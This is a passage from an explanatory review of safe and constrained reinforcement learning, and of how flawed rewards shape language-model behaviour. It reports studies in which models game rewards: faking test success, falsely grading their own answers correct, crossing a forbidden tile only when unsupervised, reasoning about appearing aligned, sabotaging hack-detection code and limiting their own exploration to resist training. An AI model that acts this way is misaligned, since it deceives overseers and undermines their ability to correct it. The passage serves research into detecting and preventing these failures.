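where $\hat C(t)$ is the cost per episode after $t$ steps of training, which runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. Unlike the total that Liu and colleagues used, this measure doesn't let cautious periods cancel out harmful ones. If an agent has a cost of 75 for half of training and 15 for the rest, its average overshoot is 1, or one full limit, even though its final policy is safe.

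They calculated the overshoot for PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS at the easiest level. P3O learned fastest on average but had the highest overshoot on every task except one. On the humanoid's running task, its average overshoot was larger than the limit itself, although its final cost was only 19. PPOLag and PPOPID also exceeded the limit during training on that task but finished within it. FOCOPS did not exceed the limit, but it barely learned to run. On every task where PPOLag or PPOPID exceeded the limit, PPOPID did so less, as expected from its damped penalty.

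These violations hurt nobody in a simulator, but if an agent learned in the real world, P3O's final cost of 19 would be a poor measure of the harm the agent had caused while learning.

### Adding a constraint after the habit has formed

CRAX's transfer test comes closest to showing whether a constraint can undo behaviour that reward has already strengthened. Tomilin and colleagues trained a policy with ordinary PPO, without any constraint, on the hardest level for half the available steps. They then trained the resulting policy with constrained methods for the other half. Ray and colleagues had recommended a similar experiment in 2019 that keeps the task the same but changes the safety requirements.

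The clearest failure came on a task where a two-jointed robot arm has to reach a target without passing over hazards. After transfer, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit. But PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS all met the limit when they trained with the constraint from the start, with average costs between 21 and 24. PPO, trained without a constraint for the full period, had a cost of 106. Tomilin and colleagues concluded that unconstrained policies have trouble adapting to safety on this task.

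This result is consistent with lock-in but does not establish it. The transferred agents had half as many constrained steps as the agents that trained directly, and might have met the limit with more training. A fairer comparison would give a new agent the same shortened period of constrained training. Researchers would also need to check whether the transferred agents were still sampling safe movements, because a growing penalty could not help if they had stopped.

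Transfer improved the results on the task of placing feet between danger zones. Agents that trained directly were too cautious and earned little reward. PPOLag earned 2,076 points at a cost of 15, well below the limit. The transferred agents made better use of the permitted cost. Full unconstrained training on this task ended at a cost of 37, so the transferred agents already knew how to walk and had to correct their habit only modestly. On the arm task, the cost had to fall by about three quarters. That difference may explain the opposite results, although Tomilin and colleagues did not test it. Transfer brought no improvement on the steering task or the low-ceiling task.

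In another experiment, agents practised on the two easier levels before the hardest one, with the constraint in place throughout and the same total number of steps. This curriculum improved on direct training for the low-ceiling and danger-zone tasks, and for the arm task with every method except PPOPID. It did not help with steering. An early habit can therefore help or hinder later learning, and on the arm task a constrained start gave better results than an unconstrained one.

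### Why agents underestimate cost

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, traced many violations during training to underestimates of future cost. An agent trying to reduce cost tends to pick actions whose cost it has underestimated, just as an agent in offline learning tends to pick actions whose reward it has overestimated, and the error spreads in the same way. They compared estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes and found that both CPO and PID Lagrangian consistently underestimated cost.

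Their remedy, MICE, keeps a memory of states where the agent recently incurred a cost. When the agent enters a new state, MICE finds the ten most similar states in the memory and adds an extra cost of

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th remembered state and $\xi$ is 0.001. Before rescaling, the extra cost is about 3.2 if all ten distances are zero, 0.95 if they are 0.1, and 0.1 if they are 1. A state close to past trouble therefore looks more harmful than the ordinary estimate would suggest. A weight on the extra cost shrinks when estimates become too high, so that the agent does not stay too cautious.

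Gao and colleagues ran each method six times on four Safety Gym tasks and four running tasks. MICE violated the limit less than the other methods and achieved similar or higher rewards. On the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Adding a fixed amount to every cost estimate worked less well. It reduced reward, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3, so MICE's advantage came from raising the right estimates.

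The memory holds only states that have already incurred a cost, so unless designers fill it with earlier recordings, the agent has to enter some dangerous states before it can avoid similar ones. The simulator in these experiments also supplied every cost without error, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real measurements may be noisy.

### Agents that stop doing the task

An agent can meet almost any limit by doing very little. On CRAX's hardest walking task, a six-legged spider has to keep four of its feet off the ground. Ordinary PPO earned 15.6 points with a cost of 136. PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO, whose results are counted as safe in the table above, had costs below 2 but earned at most 0.1 points each.

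Such caution can be a form of lock-in too. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives an example in which CPO can never recover from it. In the first state, one action ends the task and the other leads to a second state, where the agent can earn a reward safely or do something harmful. The best policy is to go to the second state and act safely. But an agent that still sometimes does harm there exceeds a cost limit of zero, so CPO takes a recovery step. The fastest way to reduce cost is to avoid the second state rather than learn to act safely there. If the agent initially goes there 20 percent of the time, CPO never raises that share, so the agent never earns more than 20 percent of the best possible reward.

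Lagrangian methods have a different problem when the cost limit is zero. The cost can never be below the limit, so the penalty can rise but never fall. If the penalty starts too low, the agent may do harm for a long time, and if it becomes too high, the agent stays overcautious.

Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction, 75 percent in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. In the example, this lets the agent become safer in the second state without avoiding it. Wagner and colleagues proved that, from any starting policy, an ideal version reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost. The proof assumes a finite problem and exact knowledge of what each policy would earn, so the agent never has to discover an untried action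 by sampling it.

They compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of zero and five runs each. Safety Gymnasium is a later version of Safety Gym. These are some of the results for steering a point robot to goals among many hazards:

| Method | Average reward | Episodes without any violation |
|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 68% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 86% |
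| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 79% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 47% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 34% |

SB-TRPO offered a better compromise than most of its rivals, but it still broke a rule in about a third of episodes on a task meant to allow no violations. On easier tasks, in which a car circled an arena or two robots moved under a speed limit, 98 to 100 percent of episodes were free of violations. CPO was equally safe on one of the speed-limit tasks and earned about as much, so CPO is not always overcautious. These figures describe the policies at the end of training, because Wagner and colleagues assume that violations during training do no damage. They recommend adding other safeguards when the agent is in use.

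A looser cost limit doesn't always increase reward much. When Wagner and colleagues allowed the rival methods a cost of 15, they became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly.

### Language models with a separate cost for harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues applied the Lagrangian method to a language model in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They asked people to judge the helpfulness and harmfulness of answers separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmfulness judgments. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from 53 percent to about 2.5 percent, and the answers became more helpful.

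Later work changed the training procedure and the constraint. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) showed that, in theory, developers can train a model for helpfulness first and harmlessness afterwards and still reach the best constrained policy. In practice, this depends on the helpful model still producing enough harmless answers to learn from. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) replaced limits on average cost with penalties for violations on each prompt, because an average allows very safe answers to some prompts to offset harmful answers to others.

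### Harm that the cost does not record

Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the problem, because designers can misspecify the cost just as they can the reward. Their own benchmark has harmless gaps of this kind. The robot can hit a fragile vase in the easier goal task and a pillar in the easier pushing task without incurring any cost. CRAX has a similar omission, since the block the agent pushes can pass through hazards freely.

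Like the safety measures in safe exploration, a cost gives the agent no direct reason to avoid harm that the cost does not record. A constraint can still remove some unrecorded harm, because recorded and unrecorded harms often occur together. For example, if counting near misses moves vans away from the school, it also reduces exhaust fumes there, even though nobody measured them.

A constraint can also increase unrecorded harm. Suppose there is a third route, Mill Road, where vans deliver 7.5 parcels per trip. Per 100 trips, they have no near misses with pedestrians but 6 with cyclists. The constraint counts only near misses with pedestrians. Without it, every van uses School Lane, and there are 5 near misses per 100 trips, all with pedestrians. With a limit of 2, the best policy sends 40 percent of vans down School Lane and the rest down Mill Road. Near misses with pedestrians fall to 2,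 but those with cyclists rise to 3.6, so the total rises to 5.6.

None of the robot benchmarks would detect this harm, because they measure safety with the same cost that the agent trains on. To find it, researchers would have to measure something the training signal leaves out, as Leike and colleagues did with the hidden performance scores in their gridworlds.

Ray and colleagues reply that constraints can be combined with methods for learning what people want. Developers can train a cost function on human judgments, as Safe RLHF later did. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that a learned rule against hitting people would transfer between tasks more easily than a learned reward for assembling a particular product. Their experiments, which use hand-written costs, do not test this conjecture.

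## Experiments with language-model agents trained on flawed rewards

Çağatan and Zhao turned the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, including the hidden performance scores, into text games for language models. The prompt contains a grid of characters, identifies the one the model controls, and lists four possible moves. It does not mention a goal, rewards or dangers.

The researchers trained four open-weight Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used only the observed reward for training but also recorded the hidden score. Before training, all four models did very badly on both measures. Afterwards, in the two games where the measures differ, observed reward had risen well above the hidden score. This gap was absent before training, so training on the reward had produced it.

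Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration. In their view, the models are competent enough from the start to pursue whatever reward is easiest to reach, so they settle on a harmful strategy before they find the safe one. If so, these games are cases of the untried alternative. We can check this against the reward rules, which show how much the safe behaviour would have earned.

### How GRPO works

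Çağatan and Zhao used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common policy gradient method for language models. It repeats four steps:

1. The model plays the game several times from the same starting position (four times in this study).
2. Each run gets one score, its total reward.
3. The score is turned into an advantage by comparing it with the other runs in the group.
4. Training makes the words that the model wrote in runs with a positive advantage more likely, and the words in runs with a negative advantage less likely.

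If $R_i$ is the reward of run $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_4)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_4)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. If all four runs earn the same reward, there is nothing to learn from them. If they differ only slightly, dividing by a small standard deviation makes the slight difference count as much as a large one.

### Absent Supervisor

In the game Absent Supervisor, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The short route crosses a forbidden tile. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. The agent loses 30 points for crossing the tile if the supervisor is present and none otherwise, but the hidden score deducts 30 points in both cases. In the version described in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the short route takes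 3 steps and the safe one takes 9.

| Behaviour | Observed reward, supervised | Observed reward, unsupervised | Average observed reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the short route | 17 | 47 | 32 | 17 |
| Takes the short route only when unsupervised | 41 | 47 | 44 | 29 |
| Always takes the safe route | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |

Without a supervisor, the short route across the tile earns 6 points more than the safe route, so the reward is wrong. With a supervisor, the safe route earns 24 points more, so an agent that still crosses the tile is missing a better option. An agent that explored perfectly would behave as in the middle row, breaking the rule only when unsupervised.

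Two of the three training runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, and the third stalled. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. The gap is about 15 points in both cases, as expected if the model crosses the tile in every unsupervised episode.

The largest model's scores do not fit Çağatan and Zhao's claim that the models never discover the safe route, though the claim may be true of the smaller models. A model that always crossed the tile could not average more than 34 points, even if the goal were a single step away. The largest model reached 40, so it must have avoided the tile in many supervised episodes, or about two thirds of them if the routes are as long as in the table. It had apparently found the safe route and was learning to use it only under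 supervision. Its training stopped before the scores had settled, so it might have moved further towards this behaviour with more training.

GRPO can turn against the safe route even after the model has tried it. Here are two possible groups of unsupervised runs:

| Runs | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Two short routes, one safe route, one failure to reach the goal | 47, 47, 41, −50 | 0.62, 0.62, 0.48, −1.73 |
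| Three short routes, one safe route | 47, 47, 47, 41 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

In the first group, training strengthens the safe route because it is much better than failing. Once the model reliably reaches the goal, the safe route gets the same negative advantage that failure got before, even though it earns only 6 points less than the short route.

The agents that Leike and colleagues trained in 2017 also learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent. They were small neural networks with no knowledge of language, so agents can learn this behaviour without a language model's initial competence.

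IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML that found a similar reward error. Models answered questions and graded their own answers. When audits were infrequent, they learned to report that they were right whether or not they were. They found this trick by chance, and the reward then strengthened it. In another task, the reward measured how many word sequences a summary shared with a reference text, and gaming that measure earned reward from the start. Chance affected how soon the models found an exploit, but in both tasks the exploit did earn more reward.

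### Boat Race

Boat Race is the simplified version of CoastRunners in which racing around the track and moving back and forth over one arrow square earn the same observed reward. Both earn half a point per step, so neither can earn more than 25 points in the 50 steps that Çağatan and Zhao allow. Their paper gives the highest observed reward as about 50, which is correct only for the original 100-step game.

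After training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models shuffled, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. The much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no training on the game, raced around the track, with an observed reward of 24.07 and a hidden score of 48.42 out of 50. The small difference in observed reward does not mean that racing yields more, because each wasted step lowers a boat's reward by 1.5 points on average, and two are enough to bring a shuffling boat down from 25 to 22.

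Perfect racing and perfect shuffling therefore earn the same reward in Boat Race. Çağatan and Zhao call racing the globally optimal policy and blame the failure on the models never trying it. But if one run in a group of four raced perfectly and the other three shuffled perfectly, GRPO would not favour any of them. When rewards are tied, training amplifies whichever behaviour is more common at the start. That is probably shuffling, because it repeats the same two moves, while a lap requires the right move on each of eight squares.

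Agents that don't use language learn the same behaviour. The agents in Leike and colleagues' experiments also shuffled back and forth. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) had to use the hidden score to train boats that behaved well, because boats trained on the observed reward find the exploit on their own.

Information from outside the reward can encourage an agent to race. When Çağatan and Zhao told another large model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its task was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22 without any training. Its observed reward rose too, from −20 to 7, so the instruction also helped it play more competently.

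### Island Navigation

Island Navigation best fits the diagnosis of an exploration failure. A robot has to reach a goal without entering the water, which ends the episode. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal, so a good route earns about 45. The observed reward and the hidden score are the same.

The 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models learned to walk into the water. They seemed to treat the water as the goal, perhaps because reaching either one ends the episode. If two runs in a group enter the water after 3 and 5 steps and two wander for all 50, the rewards are −3, −5, −50 and −50, and the advantages are about 1.0, 1.0, −1.0 and −1.0. Training therefore reinforces walking into the water, because it loses less reward than wandering.

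A single success would change this. If one of the wandering runs had reached the goal and earned 45, its advantage would have been 1.4, and the two drowning runs would have had advantages close to zero. But if the model reaches the goal once in 1,000 runs, only 0.4 percent of groups will contain a success.

The 7-billion-parameter model also kept walking into the water. With 14 billion parameters, one training run reached nearly the maximum score, but the result did not hold across random seeds. Whether an agent discovers an alternative it has not tried typically depends on luck in this way. Leike and colleagues' agents eventually solved the game too, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times.

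It is less clear that competence was to blame. Four larger models scored between 44 and 46 without any training on the game, so reading the grid more accurately was enough to avoid the trap that the small models fell into by misreading it.

Training worked well in the remaining game, Distributional Shift, where the agent has to get around a lake of lava. All four models started with scores below −50 and improved steadily. Reward training can therefore teach these models safe behaviour when the reward is right and they find the safe route often enough.

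### Why the remedies failed

Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways to improve exploration:

| Remedy | Games with reported results | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, which compares individual moves made from the same position | Absent Supervisor, Island Navigation | Same habits as with GRPO |
| A prompt that encourages exploration | Absent Supervisor | More exploration at first, then the short route |
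| Showing the model its last 10 steps instead of 2 | Absent Supervisor | Same habit |
| A small bonus for varied output (0.01) | All four | Same habits |
| A large bonus for varied output (0.1) | All four | Incoherent output and unstable rewards |

They conclude that reward hacking resists the standard remedies. But they report results for the exploration prompt and the longer history only in Absent Supervisor, where the short route earns more in half of the episodes. A model that explores well should take it in those episodes. Judging individual moves more accurately can't remove the error either, and in Boat Race it couldn't favour one strategy over the other, since both bring the same rewards in the same order.

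Island Navigation is a fairer test of the remedies, so their failures there are evidence against them. GiGPO can't reinforce a move that no run has made. A bonus for varied wording may change how a model phrases its reasoning without making it follow a different route for ten steps in a row. Çağatan and Zhao similarly argue that the agent needs a sustained commitment to another route. They did not report whether the exploration prompt would have helped in this game, which would have been the most informative test.

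A separate measure of harm was more effective. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, a language model with fixed parameters played several of the gridworlds and wrote itself rules between rounds. In one version, it also received an unexplained warning after each dangerous step. With these warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically took the longer route in the box game, which leaves the box retrievable, and earned 43 points on both the observed reward and the hidden score. When it reflected on reward alone, it earned 45 on the observed reward and 35 on the hidden score.

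Reflecting on reward could undo safe behaviour. In Boat Race, Claude raced correctly by default, but after three rounds of reflection without warnings, its median hidden score fell from 20 to −10. Its observed reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the new strategy was worse on both measures, although the paper calls this reward hacking.

The warnings came from the hidden score, so in practice someone would have to build a detector for the harm. False alarms did limited damage on average, but in Absent Supervisor the model went back to the short route when a fifth or more of the harmless steps set off a warning.

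### Entropy collapse

The bonus for varied output is meant to prevent *entropy collapse*, in which a model loses variety during training until it almost always continues in the same way. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln \pi(a).$$

In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and the agent stopped exploring. For comparison, a choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 0.69. In a two-word choice, the agent's drop would correspond to the less likely word going from a probability of about 5 percent to just over 1 percent.

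Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this happens. To a first approximation, and if strengthening one word doesn't affect the others, the change in entropy is proportional to

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A(a)\,L(a)\,\pi(a)\big],$$

where $A(a)$ is the advantage of word $a$ and $L(a)$ is the logarithm of its probability minus the average logarithm. Rewarding a word that is already likely reduces entropy, and rewarding an unlikely one increases it. A well-pretrained model's likely answers tend to be good ones, so training on reward usually narrows its output.

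GRPO can speed up entropy collapse through *clipping*, which stops an update from raising a word's probability by more than about 20 percent of its current value. A word at 50 percent can rise to 60 percent in one update, but a word at 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, so good but rare choices recover slowly. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising this limit to 28 percent prevented the collapse in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. It also reports that entropy fell faster with more updates on the same batch of answers, and that less varied training data made the collapse worse.

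Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on competition mathematics and on tasks that involve using apps. Training with GRPO removed nearly 90 percent of the entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are. When the researchers took models trained on one kind of task and trained them on the other, those that had lost this variety learned the second task much less well than those that had kept it. This is direct evidence that earlier reward training can hold back later learning. The rewards in the experiment were sound and the behaviour was harmless, but the same loss of variety could make it harder to correct a harmful habit after developers fix the reward.

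Rounding errors may explain some reports of entropy collapse. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds probabilities in a way that makes the upper clipping limit take effect too early. When they corrected the rounding and used a more precise number format, one method that had lost entropy gained it instead.

Low entropy is not always harmful, since a model that has found the right answer gains little by varying it. Jin and colleagues found only weak correlations between entropy and accuracy on most of their benchmarks, and on one coding benchmark, accuracy rose as entropy fell. Low entropy is a problem when variety disappears before the model has found the better behaviour. *Long-MDR* (2026) reports this in research agents that use tools over more than 75 turns. Their entropy dropped sharply while their reward was still below the level they could eventually reach,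 and one early choice could decide the course of the whole search.

### What an entropy bonus can do

An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H$ to the objective, where $H$ is the policy's entropy and $\alpha$ sets the bonus's strength. When the agent makes a single choice among complete behaviours, the best policy chooses each behaviour $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(a)/\alpha}$, where $r(a)$ is its reward. Two behaviours with the same reward therefore end up equally likely, even if one was more likely before training. If these are the only two behaviours and one is harmful, the agent still chooses it half of the time.

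The bonus helps less when the reward is wrong. In an unsupervised episode of Absent Supervisor, the short route earns 6 points more than the safe one. With $\alpha$ = 1 point, the short route would be about 400 times as likely as the safe one. With $\alpha$ = 6, it would still be 2.7 times as likely, and no positive bonus could make the safe route more likely than the short one.

The entropy bonus is most useful when an alternative is untried, but its strength is hard to set. Jin and colleagues write that a small coefficient has no effect and a large one makes entropy rise rapidly, much as Çağatan and Zhao found. An adaptive bonus, which switches on only when entropy falls below its starting level, worked better. With it, accuracy on competition mathematics kept improving and overtook that of the model without a bonus.

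The timing of the bonus also matters. After entropy collapsed, *Long-MDR* resumed training from an earlier version of the model with a stronger bonus and smaller steps. It warns that the same bonus can disrupt training if applied before the collapse, while the model is still exploring enough. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) suggests that entropy collapse may be one of the central challenges in scaling up this kind of training, and notes that older remedies can make training unstable or limit reward gains.

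All these remedies assume that a model explores less only as a side effect of training. But *Exploration Hacking* found that researchers can also train models to limit their own exploration and so resist later training, though current frontier models do not do this on their own.

### A model that mixes two behaviours

Training on a reward can also change behaviour on tasks that the reward never covers. Barzdukas and colleagues showed this with a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, and multiple-choice science questions. They put one of two labels, A or B, in front of each question, and the questions were identical under both labels.

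The researchers first trained the model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions with label A and refuses those with label B, while Bob does the opposite. Each begins by giving their name, so they could tell which character the model was imitating. After this stage, the model chose each name about half of the time.

Next, they trained the model using only questions with label A, rewarding each correct answer but not the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

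Accuracy rose but did not double when the probability of Alice doubled, because the researchers always took the model's most likely answer, which exaggerates small imbalances in the original mixture. When they instead sampled answers at random in a preliminary test, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

The questions were the same under both labels, so their difficulty doesn't explain the fall to zero under label B. Training selected Alice because she answered under label A, and the model also adopted her refusals under label B. A third character that answered under both labels would have earned the same reward as Alice in training, so the reward would not have favoured it over her.

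The result also held for three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. It held when the researchers replaced the labels with two different sets of questions, and largely held when they replaced the names with reasoning in English or Chinese. A larger version used six labels and 20 characters, each of whom answered under three labels. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one character who answered under all three. Accuracy rose to about 60 percent on those labels and fell to zero on the others.

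Barzdukas and colleagues planted these behaviours themselves, so their experiment shows that reward training can cause such a failure but not how often it happens in ordinary models. An ordinary model may not contain such separate behaviours, and strengthening one good answer may improve its other answers. The researchers also struggled to make the experiment more realistic in several ways at once.

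In another version of the experiment, two of three characters tied on reward. The labels were years, and the characters answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. They made up 80, 15 and 5 percent of the imitation data, respectively. The researchers then trained the model on reward using questions from 2025, which both the 2025 and 2026 characters answer. The 2025 character started with a three-to-one lead over the 2026 character. After training, its share was 81 percent, which left at most 19 percent for the 2026 character, so its lead had grown to more than four to one. This agrees with the proof that training amplifies an early lead, although random variation could also have contributed.

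A second round of training, on questions from 2026, raised the share of answers given as the 2026 character to 96 percent. This worked because the model still sometimes answered as that character after the first round. If the first round had continued until it never did, every answer to a 2026 question would have been an unrewarded refusal, leaving the second round nothing to reinforce.

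## Evidence from developers' training of large models

Barzdukas and colleagues planted the behaviours that their reward training then selected. Companies that train much larger models have found unwanted behaviours that nobody planted, and a few have published accounts of how those behaviours spread and how they responded.

### A hack that spread

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, studied what else changes when a model learns to cheat on real coding tasks. They first told a pretrained model about several hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents describing them. One hack was to make the test program exit with a success signal before any test had run. They then trained the model to earn reward in coding environments (sets of tasks with the programs that score them) from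 Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable.

The model began to do worse on tests unrelated to coding at about the point in training when it learned to hack its rewards. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacks, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. Training had not rewarded either behaviour. Researchers call this kind of spread from one bad behaviour to others *emergent misalignment*.

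Ordinary safety training, which consisted of chat-like requests, removed only part of the misbehaviour. Afterwards the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Safety training can only reinforce or discourage what the model does during that training, so agentic behaviour that never came up could survive. More varied safety training worked better.

Because the researchers supplied the hacks, their experiment does not show whether a model would find them alone. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, found hacks without help. In one environment, GPT-OSS could not overwrite the tests or write special cases for them, so it replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success. Neither model became severely misaligned. *(Some) Natural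 Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced part of Anthropic's result in other models, including the small Olmo-7b. Its worst examples came from models that had read about the hacks in their prompts, but some models trained on invented documents misbehaved more often overall. Learning to hack can therefore lead to other misbehaviour, but it doesn't always, and these experiments differ in too many ways to show why.

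### Permission to hack

MacDiarmid and colleagues limited the spread from hacking to other misbehaviour by adding a line to the training prompt that presented the hack as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The model still hacked in more than 99 percent of attempts, but its misbehaviour on other tests fell by 75 to 90 percent. In a related experiment, summarized on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained a model to imitate examples of hacking, with prompts that asked for the hacks, and the model did not learn to hack.

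One explanation is that permitting a hack lets a model that tries to do what its user wants earn as much reward as one that will do anything for reward. Suppose honest work succeeds 80 percent of the time and the hack always does. Without permission, the first model works honestly and earns 0.8 on average, while the second hacks and earns 1. If the prompt permits the hack, both can use it and earn 1. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly suggests that inoculation prompting can help aligned motives earn close to the highest possible reward. The motive that was more common at the start then has the advantage, and this is probably the aligned one if the model has already had some training as a helpful assistant.

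The method leaves the faulty reward in place, so the model doesn't practise the honest solution. Developers also have to know which environments permit cheating, and if they do, they could often fix those environments.

### Predicting which behaviours will spread

Before training Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, the company Reflection tried to forecast how the model's behaviour would change (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Reflection assumed that a behaviour spreads according to how common it is at the start and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives.

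Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction $\pi$ of attempts, and its reward is $g$ standard deviations above that of the other attempts in the group. Its average advantage is then $g(1-\pi)$, and that of the other attempts is $-g\pi$. As in the policy gradient, each side's logit moves in proportion to its frequency times its advantage. The behaviour's logit rises by $\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$ per batch, where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training method, and the logit for everything else falls by the same amount. The log-odds $L$ of the behaviour therefore change at the rate

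$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi).$$

The behaviour spreads if $g$ is positive, declines if it is negative, and stays at the same frequency if it is zero. Its frequency changes most slowly when the behaviour is very rare or nearly universal. If $g$ stays constant, a behaviour that starts at 1 percent takes about eight times as long to reach 50 percent as one that starts at 10 percent, and one that starts at 0.1 percent takes about 76 times as long.

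Reflection fitted the constant $\kappa\eta$ on a single run and used it for all the others. It measured everything else at the start of training, from a few dozen groups of scored attempts. Across 318 runs, the correlation between predicted and actual gains in reward was 0.79. A simpler forecast, based on the model's performance when given several tries at a task, had a correlation of 0.46. The two forecasts explained about 62 and 21 percent of the variance in gains, respectively.

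The 318 runs tested a companion equation for total reward, in which reward rises faster when attempts differ more in their scores. The behaviour equation has less evidence to support it. It correctly predicted whether certain bad habits would grow or shrink under different rewards, and Reflection used it to design changes that suppressed them. The habits were mild, such as overuse of templates and unnecessary formatting, so these results do not show that the equation can predict sabotage or deception.

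A forecast made at the start of training can also miss a later switch to the hack if it holds $g$ constant. In Geodesic's example of a reward error, $g$ for honest work starts positive and turns negative once the failures are gone.

Chance also matters when a behaviour is rare. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on a puzzle in which a familiar rule stops working. When the right action was rare, each run learned it everywhere or not at all. They could predict which runs would learn it from the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action would succeed. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning it. If the right action succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and each group has eight attempts, a run would need about 4,400 groups in total to reach 35. The threshold depended on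 the learning rate and the size of the model, and the largest model tested had 85 million parameters.

Developers can shorten the wait for a desired behaviour to appear by making it more common before reinforcement learning. Beam rarely declined to answer, so a reward for declining would have had little to reinforce. Reflection first trained Beam to imitate examples, about two thirds of which were refusals to guess, and then gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Confident errors fell during training, while accuracy on questions that Beam could answer stayed roughly stable. An earlier reward with five levels had failed because the model learned to choose wording that the judge wrongly scored as showing the right degree of confidence.

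### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, partway through a training run, the company found Mythos Preview, one of its Claude models, writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from training prompts that did mention one. The model also added many disclaimers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, resumed from a *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the model) that predated both habits, and changed the training environments so that the model would not learn them again.

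Reflection's equation helps show how this differs from training a habit away. Suppose a habit has grown from 1 to 90 percent. If developers correct the reward so that the habit earns nothing extra, $g$ is zero and the habit stays at 90 percent. To reduce it, they have to penalize it, and if the penalty is as strong as the original advantage, getting back to 1 percent takes as much training as the growth did. Returning to a checkpoint from before the habit grew restores the 1 percent immediately, and a neutral reward is then enough to keep it there. But if the developers don't fix the environments, the habit will have its original advantage and will probably grow again.

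A penalty also requires someone to detect the habit each time, and it may teach the model to hide the habit instead of dropping it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four controlled environments and found that some learned shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove. Returning to a checkpoint avoids this problem because the restored parameters predate the training that produced the habit.

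Returning a model to an earlier checkpoint discards everything useful it has learned since, so the method suits habits that developers catch early. Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards until late in training. Returning to a checkpoint from reward training also cannot remove a habit that the model acquired before that training began.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for reward hacking, broken tasks or other faults, and reinstated them only after repairs. Even so, human reviewers sometimes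 dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training.

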